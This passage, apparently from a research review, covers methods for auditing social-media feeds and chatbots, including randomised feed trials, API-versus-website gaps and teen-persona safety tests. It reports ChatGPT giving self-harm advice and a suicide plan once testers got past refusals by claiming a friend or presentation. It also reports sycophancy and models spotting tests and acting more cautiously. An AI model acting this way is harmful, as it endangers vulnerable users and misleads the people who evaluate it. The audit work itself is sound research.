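The bot experiment uses the viewing histories of real people, where an ordinary sock-puppet audit uses invented personas. These people include heavy consumers of far-right videos, who are rare and seldom volunteer for research. The experiment also compares two exactly specified courses of viewing, which neither a panel nor a simple log does. Researchers could adapt the method to chatbots by replaying real users' chat records.

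But the outcome measured is still the partisanship of videos, and the experiment did not collect the panel members' opinions. A far-right video could change a viewer's mind whether the viewer found it through a recommendation or a search. A moderate video might be more persuasive, or might make a hostile viewer angrier. Hosseinmardi and colleagues write that popular accounts of algorithms' "manipulative impact" are overstated, though they accept that problematic content can harm the people who consume it. Their data bear on whether the recommender leads people to partisan videos, but not on how those videos affect viewers.

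Adding a survey alone does not solve this. Chen and colleagues had measures of most participants' racial resentment and hostile sexism from 2018, before the recorded viewing. People who scored higher on hostile sexism later spent more time on alternative and extremist channels, which suggests that many viewers already held such attitudes. But the researchers make no causal claim, since YouTube could have influenced those attitudes before 2018. When they repeated the questions in 2020, the answers correlated strongly with the earlier ones (0.92 for racial resentment and 0.79 for hostile sexism). This doesn't rule out an effect on heavy viewers, because so few people watched extreme channels that even large changes in their attitudes would barely alter the correlation.

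Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) reviewed this work in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* and found "essentially no research" on whether the videos people choose, or the algorithms that recommend them, change people's attitudes. To measure such changes, researchers have to alter what real people see and question them afterwards.

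## Randomised experiments on the feeds of real users

Several teams have randomly assigned real people to different feeds or recommendations and later asked everyone the same questions about politics. Comparing the groups' answers gives an estimate of the total effect on attitudes.

Many of these experiments measure affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other one. Respondents often rate each party's supporters on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers express other effects in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely answers vary between people. An effect of 0.1 SD is small. It would move someone from the middle of a sample to ahead of about 54% of it.

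### Chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the default algorithmic feed to a chronological one. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* that these users spent substantially less time on the platforms and saw more political and more untrustworthy content. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences.

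Over three months, these changes had no significant effect on polarization, political knowledge or other key attitudes. Some of the changes might make people more hostile to the other party and others less hostile, so their effects may have cancelled out. Two other experiments in the same collaboration reduced reshared posts and posts from like-minded sources. They did not change political attitudes either, according to the Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andrew Guess.

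### The dispute over emergency measures

Facebook's algorithm changed during the trial, which ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Meta made 63 temporary "break-glass" changes to the news feed in this period to limit the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, so a reader could easily mistake the control group's feed for Facebook's normal one.

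In the trial, the share of content from untrustworthy sources was 40.9% lower in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one. Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset to track views of more than a thousand news sources over about a year. They found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by around 24% after the election, and they conclude that the emergency changes may explain a considerable part of the gap in the trial.

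A rough calculation suggests how large that part could be. If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is set at 100, the algorithmic feed's is 59. Reversing a 24% cut would raise 59 to about 78, leaving a gap of 22%, or roughly half the original. The true figure could be quite different, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently and the drop in views covered only part of the trial. Bagchi and colleagues also compared time periods rather than randomly assigned groups, so they cannot fully separate the effect of Meta's changes from that of a shift in the news after the election.

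The original researchers replied in a letter to *Science*, which had published the trial. They had already cautioned in their article that the results might differ if the comparison were with another ranking system. Michael Wagner, the study's independent rapporteur, told the journal's editor that Facebook had publicly acknowledged changing its algorithm but that the researchers had not widely discussed it, Courthouse News reports. According to a press report reposted in Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing*, Meta said it had been transparent with the researchers, and both the company and its research partners said Meta had no control over the paper's conclusions.

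The criticism weakens the trial's finding about content more than its finding about attitudes. Random assignment still makes the two groups comparable, so the trial shows how a chronological feed compared with the feed Facebook was running in late 2020. Without the emergency changes, the two feeds would probably have contained more similar amounts of untrustworthy material, and that similarity gives no reason to expect a larger difference in attitudes. But the feeds might have differed more in other ways, and the exact timing and effects of most of the 63 changes are not public.

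The researchers had registered their plans in advance, but nothing required Meta to keep its algorithm constant. *Reply to González-Bailón et al*, a later contribution to the dispute, adds that other researchers cannot easily replicate findings that depend on a company's own methods of classifying content. The platforms have also changed since then. Munger, in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?*, notes that Instagram moved to a heavily algorithmic feed in the summer of 2021, so a chronological feed would now replace something very different.

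### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the Meta trial, all the users who received a chronological feed had previously used the algorithmic one. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested switching between the feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed, so the team could run the experiment without the company's help. They randomly assigned active American users to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks.

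Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had started on the chronological feed and 3,759 on the algorithmic one. The table shows the effect, in standard deviations, of switching feeds compared with staying on the same one. Brackets contain the 95% confidence interval or, where the article gives none, the P value.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching the algorithm off |
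|---|---|---|
| Use of and engagement with X | 0.14 (0.03 to 0.25) | −0.06 (−0.12 to 0.01) |
| Conservative policy priorities | 0.11 (0.02 to 0.20) | 0.04 (P = 0.15) |
| Belief that investigating Trump is unacceptable | 0.08 (0.01 to 0.16) | 0.00 (P = 0.99) |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) | 0.01 (P = 0.77) |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | 0.12 (0.04 to 0.21) | 0.02 (P = 0.45) |
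| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 (P = 0.82) | 0.00 (P = 0.88) |

People who switched the algorithm on were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively than those who stayed on the chronological feed (95% interval 1.8 to 13.0). But their feelings about the two parties did not change, and switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on any political measure.

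The evidence that the two groups differ is good, although a significant result in one and a non-significant result in the other would not prove this alone. If the effects were symmetrical, switching off would have lowered the combined index by about 0.12 SD, but the estimate is a rise of 0.02 SD. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.05 SD for this gap of 0.14 SD, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

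Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm leads people to accounts that they keep following. Among those who shared their account names, people who switched the algorithm on were 3.7 percentage points more likely to follow a conservative account (95% interval 0.5 to 7.0). When other users switched it off, the accounts they followed did not change significantly, so they kept seeing posts from those accounts in the chronological feed. In a letter to *Science*, Solomon Messing raises a similar possibility for Facebook, where recommendations of friends, pages and groups may polarize the network itself. The Meta trial began after years of such recommendations, and if he is right, a chronological feed could not undo their effect.

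This explanation fits the data but is not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more educated and more interested in hard news. The researchers still found the asymmetry after adjusting for such characteristics, but they could not rule out a difference in personality, such as a stronger desire for control. The algorithmic feed was also X's default, so many of these users had probably used it before. The trial therefore measures the effect of turning the algorithm on in 2023, which may differ from the effect of a person's first contact with it.

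### Moving hostile posts up and down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) moved one kind of post within X's algorithmic feed. Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared on screen. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. The extension could then move posts that expressed at least four of them.

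The trial ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with no intervention in the first three. Of the 1,256 people who completed it, 727 were in an experiment that moved hostile posts down their feeds. The other 529 were in an experiment that added hostile posts from other participants' feeds, matched to the user's politics. Each experiment had its own control group.

Moving the posts down cut exposure to them by 91% and warmed feelings towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on the thermometer (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1). Adding posts raised exposure by 23% and cooled feelings by 2.5 degrees (0.2 to 4.8). In short surveys within the feed, participants reported about five points less anger on a 100-point scale when posts were moved down and about five points more when posts were added. The effects on emotions were no longer significant in the survey after the trial. The peer-reviewed version appeared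 in *Science* in 2025, and Northeastern Global News reports its effects as about two degrees in each direction.

About three quarters of participants said they noticed no effect on their experience of X, so few are likely to have changed their answers to please the researchers. But the sample was selective. Everyone identified as a Democrat or Republican, agreed to use X daily in a browser, and had a feed in which at least 5% of posts were political.

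*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The sample was 9,386 people who kept an extension installed for at least a week, each randomly assigned to the normal feeds or to one of five alternatives. Two of these moved compassionate or well-reasoned posts up, and one of them also moved insults and outrage down. Two others replaced political posts, either with ones that defied stereotypes about the parties or with ones likely to interest both sides. The fifth added news from reliable and politically varied outlets.

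Across all five, the team's index of affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD. This was significant at the 5% level, which implies a 95% interval from just above zero to at most about 0.054. The gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other one narrowed by 1.5 degrees. Piccardi and colleagues found a similar change of 2.1 degrees, but theirs covers only feelings about the other party, whereas part of the 1.5 comes from people rating their own party less warmly.

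The evidence for this small effect is moderate. The team had ten primary outcomes, which makes a single result at the 5% level weaker evidence, and found nothing significant for several of them, including well-being and support for partisan violence. But the estimates for polarization pointed in the same direction for all five alternatives, and two were individually significant, those for the feed that moved outrage down and constructive posts up (0.042 SD) and the feed that added news (0.044 SD). The extension could not change feeds in phone apps, so the full effect of the same ranking may be larger.

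### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, built their own video site that resembled YouTube, using real videos and recommendations about gun control or the minimum wage. In three experiments, participants watched a starting video and then chose up to four more, each from a list of four. For half of the participants, two of the four recommendations took the same side as the video they had just watched, and for the rest, three did.

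The more slanted list raised the liberal share of the videos chosen by liberals by 6 percentage points and lowered it by 12 points among conservatives. A puppet that clicked at random would have shown a shift of about 12 points, which matches the change among conservatives but overstates the change among liberals.

Opinions on the issue barely moved. The researchers scored them from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and could reliably detect effects of 0.02 to 0.04. Only the third experiment produced significant effects on these scores. With the slanted list, conservatives scored 0.03 higher, and moderates who had started with a conservative video scored 0.05 higher. For conservatives in the gun-control experiment, the 95% interval extended no higher than 0.04.

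A fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" by having people watch a fixed series of videos about the minimum wage, which either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Increasing the extremity had no detectable effect on their opinions. Moderates did respond to whether the series was liberal or conservative, so the experiment could detect persuasion.

The four experiments had 8,883 participants in total, but sessions averaged only 23 minutes and did not draw on anyone's real watch history. The experiments provide good evidence against large, immediate effects of slanted recommendations on these two issues, but little evidence about the effects of a feed that someone has used for years.

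### Could an audit have predicted these results?

An audit of X could have predicted the change in content. Gauthier and colleagues saved the first 100 posts that some participants would have seen in each feed, and conservative posts were about 20% more common in the algorithmic feed. Morosini and colleagues recorded a similar rise with sock puppets the following year, along with a rise in polarizing posts. The trial did not find greater hostility between parties, which a reader of the audit might have expected from the rise in polarizing posts.

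Switching feeds in one direction changed people's political opinions, but switching in the other direction did not. This asymmetry would have been harder to predict from an audit, which compares the two feeds and finds the same difference whichever one a person used first. To predict it, an auditor would have needed to know which accounts people would follow and keep following.

The largest change in content did not clearly produce the largest change in opinion. The algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4% to 9.3% for Democrats, and from 52.4% to 54.2% for Republicans and independents. But the effects on attitudes seem to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' opinions hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this reliably, but it is plausible that people respond more to messages that fit their existing views.

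The effects that Piccardi and colleagues estimated also weren't proportional to exposure. If feelings had changed in proportion to the number of hostile posts, a 91% cut should have had about four times the effect of a 23% increase, but the two estimates were nearly equal in size. This is a reason for caution about simple extrapolation, but it doesn't prove that extrapolation fails, because the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a proportional response and the added posts were not the same as those the extension moved down.

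Haroon's team tested an intervention on YouTube with both sock puppets and real users. According to Liu and colleagues, nudges increased consumption of balanced news, but an experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users detected no effect on their attitudes.

The type of content people see may predict the effect on them better than the amount. The trials that changed how much hostile or constructive material people saw affected their feelings about the parties. X's algorithm, which promoted political activists and cut posts from news organizations by more than half, affected opinions on current events. This pattern is tentative because there have been so few trials. Stray and colleagues chose their five alternatives using theory and expert advice, but some results still surprised them. Adding news reduced polarization but did not significantly increase people's knowledge of the news.

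Earlier experiments with people can provide more direct evidence. Before their trial on X, Piccardi and colleagues knew that reducing the same kind of hostile content had lowered polarization in a laboratory study with a fixed feed. An audit could then have estimated how common such posts were in real feeds. None of these trials covered TikTok, so there is no comparable evidence on whether the Republican skew that Ibrahim and colleagues found there affects attitudes.

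### Effects that build up over years

The longest of these trials lasted six months. Piccardi and colleagues describe their effects as equivalent to three years or more of change in American affective polarization, based on its average rise in recent decades. This comparison indicates how large the effects are but not how long they last, and the researchers surveyed participants only once after the intervention, the day after it ended. Multiplying a one-week result by 52 would not give a reliable estimate of the effect over a year, because people may get used to a feed or their attitudes may keep shifting.

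Stray and colleagues think their trial was long enough for users to adjust, since industry experience suggests that people take about three months to adapt to a new algorithm. That may be true of how people use a platform, but political identity can take much longer to form. A trial with adults also cannot show how their opinions would have developed if they had grown up with a different feed.

Results can also depend on when a trial takes place. Pisani and colleagues used Italian Twitter data to simulate a switch to a chronological feed and found that the switch increased engagement in about a third of the months. The simulation did not measure belief, but a seven-week trial could similarly fall in an unusual period for the platform.

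### People who don't take part

Every trial measures only the people who agreed to join and stayed until the end. In the X experiment, YouGov contacted 13,265 people and screened out 3,434 who did not use the platform enough. About half of the rest completed the final survey. In the trial by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 answered the last survey. Stray and colleagues found no evidence that dropout rates differed between groups, which supports the comparison between them, but the volunteers may still differ from other users.

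Even if heavy viewers of extremist material volunteered as often as other people, a large effect on them could barely change the average. Suppose a feed shifted attitudes by one standard deviation among the 0.6% who did most of the extremist viewing in Chen and colleagues' YouTube sample, and affected nobody else. The average would move by 0.006 SD, too little for any of these trials to detect. Researchers would have to recruit such people specifically, and ethics would limit what they could show them. Liu and colleagues avoided subjects such as white nationalism and vaccine scepticism for this reason, although these subjects helped prompt the audits.

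### Effects that spread between users

A trial changes the feeds of a few thousand people on a platform used by millions. If a company changed everyone's feed, people would also encounter different posts from their friends, and politicians and journalists might write differently to suit the new ranking. Let Y(a, b) stand for a person's average attitude when that person has feed a and everybody else has feed b, with 0 for the old feed and 1 for the new one. The effect of changing the whole platform is then

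Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) = (Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0)) + (Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0))

A small trial estimates the first bracket. The second bracket is the spillover, the effect of everyone else getting the new feed on someone who already has it. The trial gives no information about this effect because almost everyone else on the platform still has the old feed.

Stray and colleagues expect spillovers to strengthen the effects they found. Less polarized people tend to like and share less polarizing posts, and creators would gain from writing constructively if the ranking rewarded it. But creators might learn to write hostile posts that the software doesn't recognize, which would weaken the effect. To measure the net effect, researchers could change the feeds of whole communities and leave other communities' feeds unchanged, but they would need groups of users who have little contact with one another and, in most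 cases, the platform's cooperation.

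## Chatbot audits with scripted questions and test accounts

A chatbot writes its replies instead of choosing from existing posts, so auditors have no catalogue to compare its output with. Users can also type anything to a chatbot, whereas a sock puppet on TikTok chooses among actions such as watching, liking or skipping a video. Most auditors therefore send every chatbot the same script of questions, as the Dutch Data Protection Authority did with its voter profiles. This makes the answers comparable, but the results apply only to those questions as the auditor worded them.

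The same question can produce different answers, because chatbots generate text partly at random. If a chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability p, the chance of seeing at least one in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, an auditor who asks twice has about a 10% chance of seeing a harmful answer, and one who asks 20 times has a 64% chance. Finding no harmful answers in a few attempts is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot is safe.

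The reply also depends on text that the user doesn't write. Companies add a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation. Many products also add remembered facts about the user and web search results. *VoteGEO-Bench* (Zhang and Xiao, 2026) analysed the sources that four language models with web search cited when answering questions about Japan's February 2026 election. Over the week before the vote, only 3% to 9% of the web pages cited on a given issue appeared on every day of data collection. Self-published sources such as candidates' and parties' websites made up 25% to 44% of citations. An audit's results can therefore change within days even if the company doesn't change its model, and a party can try to change them by rewriting its website.

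### The developer interface and the consumer product

Most people use a chatbot through a website or an app. Programmers can also send text to the underlying model through an application programming interface (API). Auditors often prefer the API because it lets them run thousands of questions cheaply and control the settings, but its answers may differ from those on the website or app.

Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, compared website and API scores for seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Between March and May 2026, they sent each version the same questions through both routes within seconds of each other. The questions came from nine standard tests of knowledge, reasoning, social bias and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Scores were on average 3.4 percentage points higher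 through the API. For one version of ChatGPT, the gap was as large as the difference between two successive models. The seven systems also ranked differently on the website and the API, with an average correlation of only 0.52 between the two sets of rankings.

The sycophancy results matter most for claims about influence. In this test, the chatbot reads two versions of a personal dispute, with the moral roles reversed in the second, and the researchers count how often it sides with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 sided with both writers 28 percentage points more often on the website than through the API, and the fast version of Gemini 3 Flash did so 19 points more often. An auditor who used only the API would have underestimated how often these products side with their users.

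The researchers could not find out why the API and website results differed. They had turned off memory and, where possible, web search. Adding publicly circulating copies of the companies' system prompts reduced the average gap, ignoring its direction, only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. The websites may have been running slightly different models, which outsiders cannot check. Whatever the cause, the API results did not accurately describe the product.

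Differences can also appear over longer conversations. For *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) ran 56 conversations with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the website and half through the API. A language model played a user with conspiratorial or delusional ideas for 20 turns, and research assistants graded each reply. Flattery, escalation, harmful advice and support for delusions counted as negative behaviour.

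ChatGPT-4o showed nearly twice as much negative behaviour through the API as on the website, while ChatGPT-5 showed somewhat less through the API. On the website, ChatGPT-4o showed about three times as much negative behaviour as ChatGPT-5, so the ratio through the API would be roughly six or more. An API audit would therefore have greatly exaggerated the improvement that users experienced. The exact ratios are uncertain because each group had only 14 conversations and the graders agreed only moderately.

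The API results also changed over time. In August 2025, an earlier project found about ten times as much negative as positive behaviour from ChatGPT-5. In October, Kirgis and colleagues used the same prompts and found more positive than negative behaviour. Differences between the projects' methods could have contributed, but the results for ChatGPT-4o stayed about the same, so a change to ChatGPT-5 is the more likely explanation.

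The interface also affects which sources a chatbot cites. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, compared website and API answers to the same questions. It found that the two had no cited website in common in 61% of cases for ChatGPT and 43% for Gemini. Schatto-Eckrodt and colleagues compared the German news sources in ChatGPT's answers. According to The Decoder, public broadcasters made up 35% of sources on the website and 12% through the API. An auditor using only the API could therefore have greatly underestimated public broadcasters' share of the sources that ordinary users saw.

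### Election questions in ten languages

Some chatbots block questions about elections. A separate filter stops the reply and displays a standard message, such as a suggestion to use a search engine. In *DSA, AIA, and LLMs*, Stanusch, Çetin and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happened in 2024 with questions that voters might ask about the European Parliament and US presidential elections.

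Gemini blocked 98% of the questions, while ChatGPT blocked very few. Microsoft's Copilot fell in between, and the share it blocked depended on the language. The team wrote 100 questions in English, translated them into nine other languages and sent each one to Copilot twice. For the European election, Copilot blocked 93% of questions in English, 28% in Dutch and 23% in Greek. For the US election, it blocked 96% in English and 20% in German.

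The researchers also varied the keywords in a smaller set of questions to see what triggered the filter. Across five languages, Copilot blocked 91% of the versions about the US election and 72% of those about the European one. But six of the ten questions about each election had no counterpart in the other set, so the keywords may not explain the whole gap. In a separate comparison of 20 nearly identical questions about each election, in ten languages, the overall blocking rates differed by only 2%, but in Dutch Copilot blocked 45% of the US questions and 25% of the European ones. The comparison between languages is more direct because the team used translations of the same questions, which native speakers checked.

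Stanusch and colleagues call it "deeply worrisome" that EU citizens might encounter different election information, or misinformation, depending on their language. Their audit supports the claim that Copilot applied its filter unevenly, but a blocking rate doesn't show how many of the unblocked answers were wrong. A Greek voter might have received a correct answer where an English-speaking voter received none. The team did find errors in ChatGPT's answers, including a claim that no EU country has compulsory voting, but counting blocked replies could not show how common such errors were. The researchers also used Dutch internet addresses wherever they could, so a Greek speaker in Athens may have seen different results.

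Three months later, the team asked Copilot 50 of the European election questions again in four languages. The blocking rate had fallen from 90% to 30% in English and from 80% to 28% in Polish. The team typed the questions by hand this time, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. Copilot had become more consistent across languages, mainly because it blocked far fewer questions in the languages where it had previously blocked the most. Microsoft had not announced the change, and the researchers discovered it by chance.

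### What a chatbot remembers about the user

A chatbot may give different answers in an established account than in a new one. Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025), in *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, recruited 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. The participants pasted 13 prepared prompts into their own accounts and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers also sent the same prompts through the API, with no user history. When asked to recommend five companies, the models included Tesla in 93% of the API answers but only 35% of the answers in real accounts.

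Personalization probably explains part of this difference, but the study also compared a website with an API. Later tests by Wang, Baumann and colleagues found that the two can differ even with memory turned off. The models are also old now. Still, it would have been wrong to conclude from the API that ChatGPT and Gemini recommended Tesla to nearly all of these 800 people.

The researchers also tried to imitate real accounts with three kinds of sock puppet. Two added earlier conversations from a public collection to the prompt, and the third added a short description of a user. The first two produced less varied recommendations than real accounts, while the third often produced more varied ones. Auditors who use a few lines of text as a persona, as in the Dutch election test, may therefore exaggerate how much a chatbot adapts to its users. Even if personas produced the right amount of variety,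 the recommendations themselves could differ from those real people get.

Giving a test account a memory is harder than writing a description. Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, wanted to compare ChatGPT accounts that remembered typical Republican or Democratic views. They wrote four pairs of opposing statements, such as "I prioritize gun rights over gun control" and its reverse. They repeated the statements ten times, but ChatGPT saved nothing. They then tried discussing each subject with the chatbot until it stored something. Eight messages about abortion gave the Democratic account a full paragraph of memory about women's autonomy, men in power and sex education. The Republican account stored nothing after 11 messages supporting gun rights, so the researchers moved on to abortion.

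They then asked each account eight questions on other subjects. Answers to the Republican persona mentioned the economy and local matters more often, while those to the Democratic persona favored democracy and global matters. The pattern also appeared when the researchers entered the four statements directly in ChatGPT's settings, which makes it more convincing. But with so few accounts and questions, some of the differences could be due to chance. The saved memories also no longer matched in length or detail, because ChatGPT had selected and worded them, so the memory comparison can't separate the effect of a user's politics from the effect of longer or more detailed notes.

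### A controlled experiment on memory

Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, avoids this problem by writing the memories directly into a system that the researcher controls. A language model in a product runs inside a harness, the software that supplies its instructions, memories and tools. Hagar's framework, TRACE, uses an open-source harness called Pi, which lets a researcher change one component, keep the rest the same and record everything the model receives.

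The experiment tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic with five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. For each question, a mock search tool always returned the same ten articles. Three each came from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning publishers, and the tenth contained a false claim or conspiracy theory. The models received either no memory or one of nine short memories about the user. Hagar ran every combination ten times, or 3,000 trials in total, and compared each answer given with a memory to one given without, using the same model, question and order of search results.

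The table shows the main results. Partisan balance is the number of right-leaning publishers among the first three citations minus the number of left-leaning ones, divided by the number of citations counted.

| Memory about the user | Outcome | Change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes a left-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +33.0 points | 28.7 to 37.7 |
| Likes a centrist publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +32.7 points | 28.0 to 37.3 |
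| Likes a right-leaning publisher | Publisher among first three citations | +39.0 points | 34.3 to 43.7 |
| Identifies as a Republican | Partisan balance | +0.125 | 0.081 to 0.166 |
| Identifies as a Democrat | Partisan balance | −0.035 | −0.072 to 0.002 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Partisan balance | +0.123 | 0.085 to 0.161 |
| Distrusts mainstream media | Misinformation article cited anywhere | +6.3 points | 2.7 to 10.0 |

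The Republican memory had about the same effect as replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in every fifth answer. A memory that the user kept a houseplant had no detectable effect, so the content of the memories mattered.

Misinformation citations rose by 6.3 points on average, but the change varied widely between models. The three OpenAI models never cited the false articles. Among Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 5.5 cited them in 24% of answers without the memory and 54% with it. The rate rose from 6% to 20% for Fable 5.1 and fell from 26% to 20% for Sonnet 5.5, but neither change was statistically significant, so the evidence of an increase is strong for only one model. The memory also described the user as developing a theory about election integrity problems, so distrust of the media may not have caused the increase by itself. A model can also cite a false article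 to correct it.

Because only the memory changed, the experiment is strong evidence that a single sentence can change which sources these models cite in this harness. Hagar states that TRACE does not reproduce commercial tools and that its findings may not apply to them. For example, ChatGPT or Claude might store hundreds of memories and not retrieve the relevant one for a question about the midterms. The publisher effect was large and appeared in nearly every comparison, so a similar effect in commercial products seems likely, but its size is hard to predict.

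A large effect on citations may change little about what a person reads, because someone who likes a publisher enough for a chatbot to store that preference probably visits the publisher anyway.

Zhang and Xiao also found that telling a model the user's party changed how much its answers mentioned each candidate, by up to 11.6 percentage points. They call this a change in the candidate's "exposure", but they measured text in generated answers, which no voters read. Their measure counts favourable and unfavourable mentions equally, so more exposure could mean more criticism.

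### Adults and software posing as teenagers

In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, tested ChatGPT with three accounts that posed as 13-year-olds. CCDH's *Is ChatGPT a real or fake friend?* (2025) describes the invented users as a depressed girl, a girl fixated on losing weight and a boy interested in alcohol and drugs. Researchers sent 20 prompts from each account about that persona's problem. ChatGPT gave one account advice on self-harm within two minutes and wrote it a suicide plan within 65 minutes. The researchers could often get around refusals by saying the information was for a friend or a presentation. PBS's *Study says ChatGPT giving teens dangerous advice on drugs, alcohol and suicide* (2025) adds that ChatGPT typically gave warnings before the dangerous details.

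The test's best-known finding is that 53% of 1,200 responses were harmful. CCDH obtained those responses from the API, not the three teenage accounts, by sending each of the same 60 prompts 20 times. The accounts show that the consumer product gave dangerous advice to users who presented themselves as children, but ChatGPT's rate of harmful responses on the website could have been higher or lower than 53%. The 1,200 responses also cover only 60 different prompts, so they show much more about how ChatGPT's answers vary from run to run than about how it responds to different questions.

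An API test can give a misleading picture of a product if it omits the product's system prompt about the user's age and safety. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 chatbots through their APIs in 32,555 conversations with simulated teenagers. The chatbots failed 43.3% of the safety checks by default, but 24.9% when a system prompt stated the user's age and told the model to focus on safety and reduce emotional dependence. Failures involving emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%, while failures to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk stayed at 52%. Because the prompt combined the user's age with safety instructions, the study does not show how much stating the age helps on its own.

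Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have reported that recent models can identify a conversation as a likely test, and in one evaluation this happened almost every time. An audit that sends 20 prompts in a row about suicide may well look like a test. If the model responds more cautiously as a result, the audit will make it look safer than it is for real users.

AI companies run similar tests on their competitors. In June 2026, WIRED revealed that Meta had used hundreds of contractors to pose as teenagers on ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. According to *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026), the contractors created accounts with stated ages under 18 and copied the replies into spreadsheets. One round, completed in August 2025, used more than 45,000 prompts. WIRED examined a spreadsheet of 3,748 prompts, including hundreds about suicide and self-harm, hundreds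 about eating disorders and at least 239 about sex or romance. The contractors wrote many of the prompts in the voice of a child in crisis.

Meta did not tell the other companies about the tests. It called the work responsible, industry-standard safety testing and denied using the replies to train its own models, but the documents WIRED saw don't show what Meta did with them, according to The Decoder. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded the AI evaluation organisation Humane Intelligence, disputes that description in eWeek's *Meta Tested ChatGPT, Gemini on High-Risk Teen Prompts*, saying that a months-long effort on this scale with accounts posing as children goes beyond the usual industry standard.

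Unlike CCDH's large-scale test, Meta's test used the consumer products with under-18 accounts, so its records could better show what those products tell users with a stated age under 18. But Meta's contractors chose prompts that the chatbots were supposed to refuse. Even perfect records of 45,000 replies would not show how often real teenagers receive harmful advice, because the prompts reflect what Meta wanted to test rather than what teenagers ask.

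### From a harmful answer to harmed teenagers

As with a video feed, one documented case is enough to prove that a chatbot gave harmful advice to a 13-year-old's account. Parents and regulators may reasonably want the company to fix that failure before learning how common it is. *Systemization of Knowledge (SoK)* (2026) summarizes a small test of 25 consumer chatbots in 75 simulated adolescent crises. Companion chatbots, designed to act as friends or partners, did worse than general-purpose ones, including at referring users to help. The test can identify failures and compare the two groups, but it averaged three conversations per chatbot, so it gives little information about how often any one chatbot fails.

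To estimate how often teenagers receive harmful advice, researchers also need to know what teenagers ask. Suppose one in every 1,000 of their messages resembles CCDH's prompts, 53% of those get a harmful answer, and no other messages do. About one message in 1,900 would then get a harmful answer. If teenagers sent ten million messages a day, that would still mean 5,300 harmful answers daily. The one-in-1,000 share is invented for this example, and CCDH measured the 53% failure rate through the API with its own wording. Real teenagers may ask less directly, give up after a refusal or never claim that a request is for a presentation.

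The number of teenagers harmed is harder still to estimate. Some would ignore the advice, and others would have found the same information through a search engine or a friend. For a few, a detailed and sympathetic reply might turn a passing thought of suicide into an attempt. A count of harmful answers also leaves out any harm a chatbot might prevent, for example by persuading someone to call a crisis line.

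*Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies extremism, tests how general-purpose and companion chatbots respond when users raise antisemitic, misogynistic or anti-migrant themes. ISD divides radicalisation into priming, reinforcement and behavioural escalation. The audit can show that a chatbot encourages an extremist line of conversation, which is a good reason to study its users. But priming and reinforcement are changes in a person's thinking, so the audit can't observe them in a test user, who has no extremist beliefs to strengthen.

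## Simulated users as stand-ins for people in conversation

A fixed list of questions cannot show what a chatbot does when someone argues with it, ignores it or asks again. To test longer conversations, many auditors have a second language model play the human side, as Kirgis and colleagues did to simulate delusional users. The simulated user can also answer questions about its opinions before and after the conversation, which an ordinary sock puppet cannot. Any difference between its answers is text from a language model, so whether it is evidence of persuasion in people depends on how closely the model's reactions match theirs.

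### How a language model plays the user

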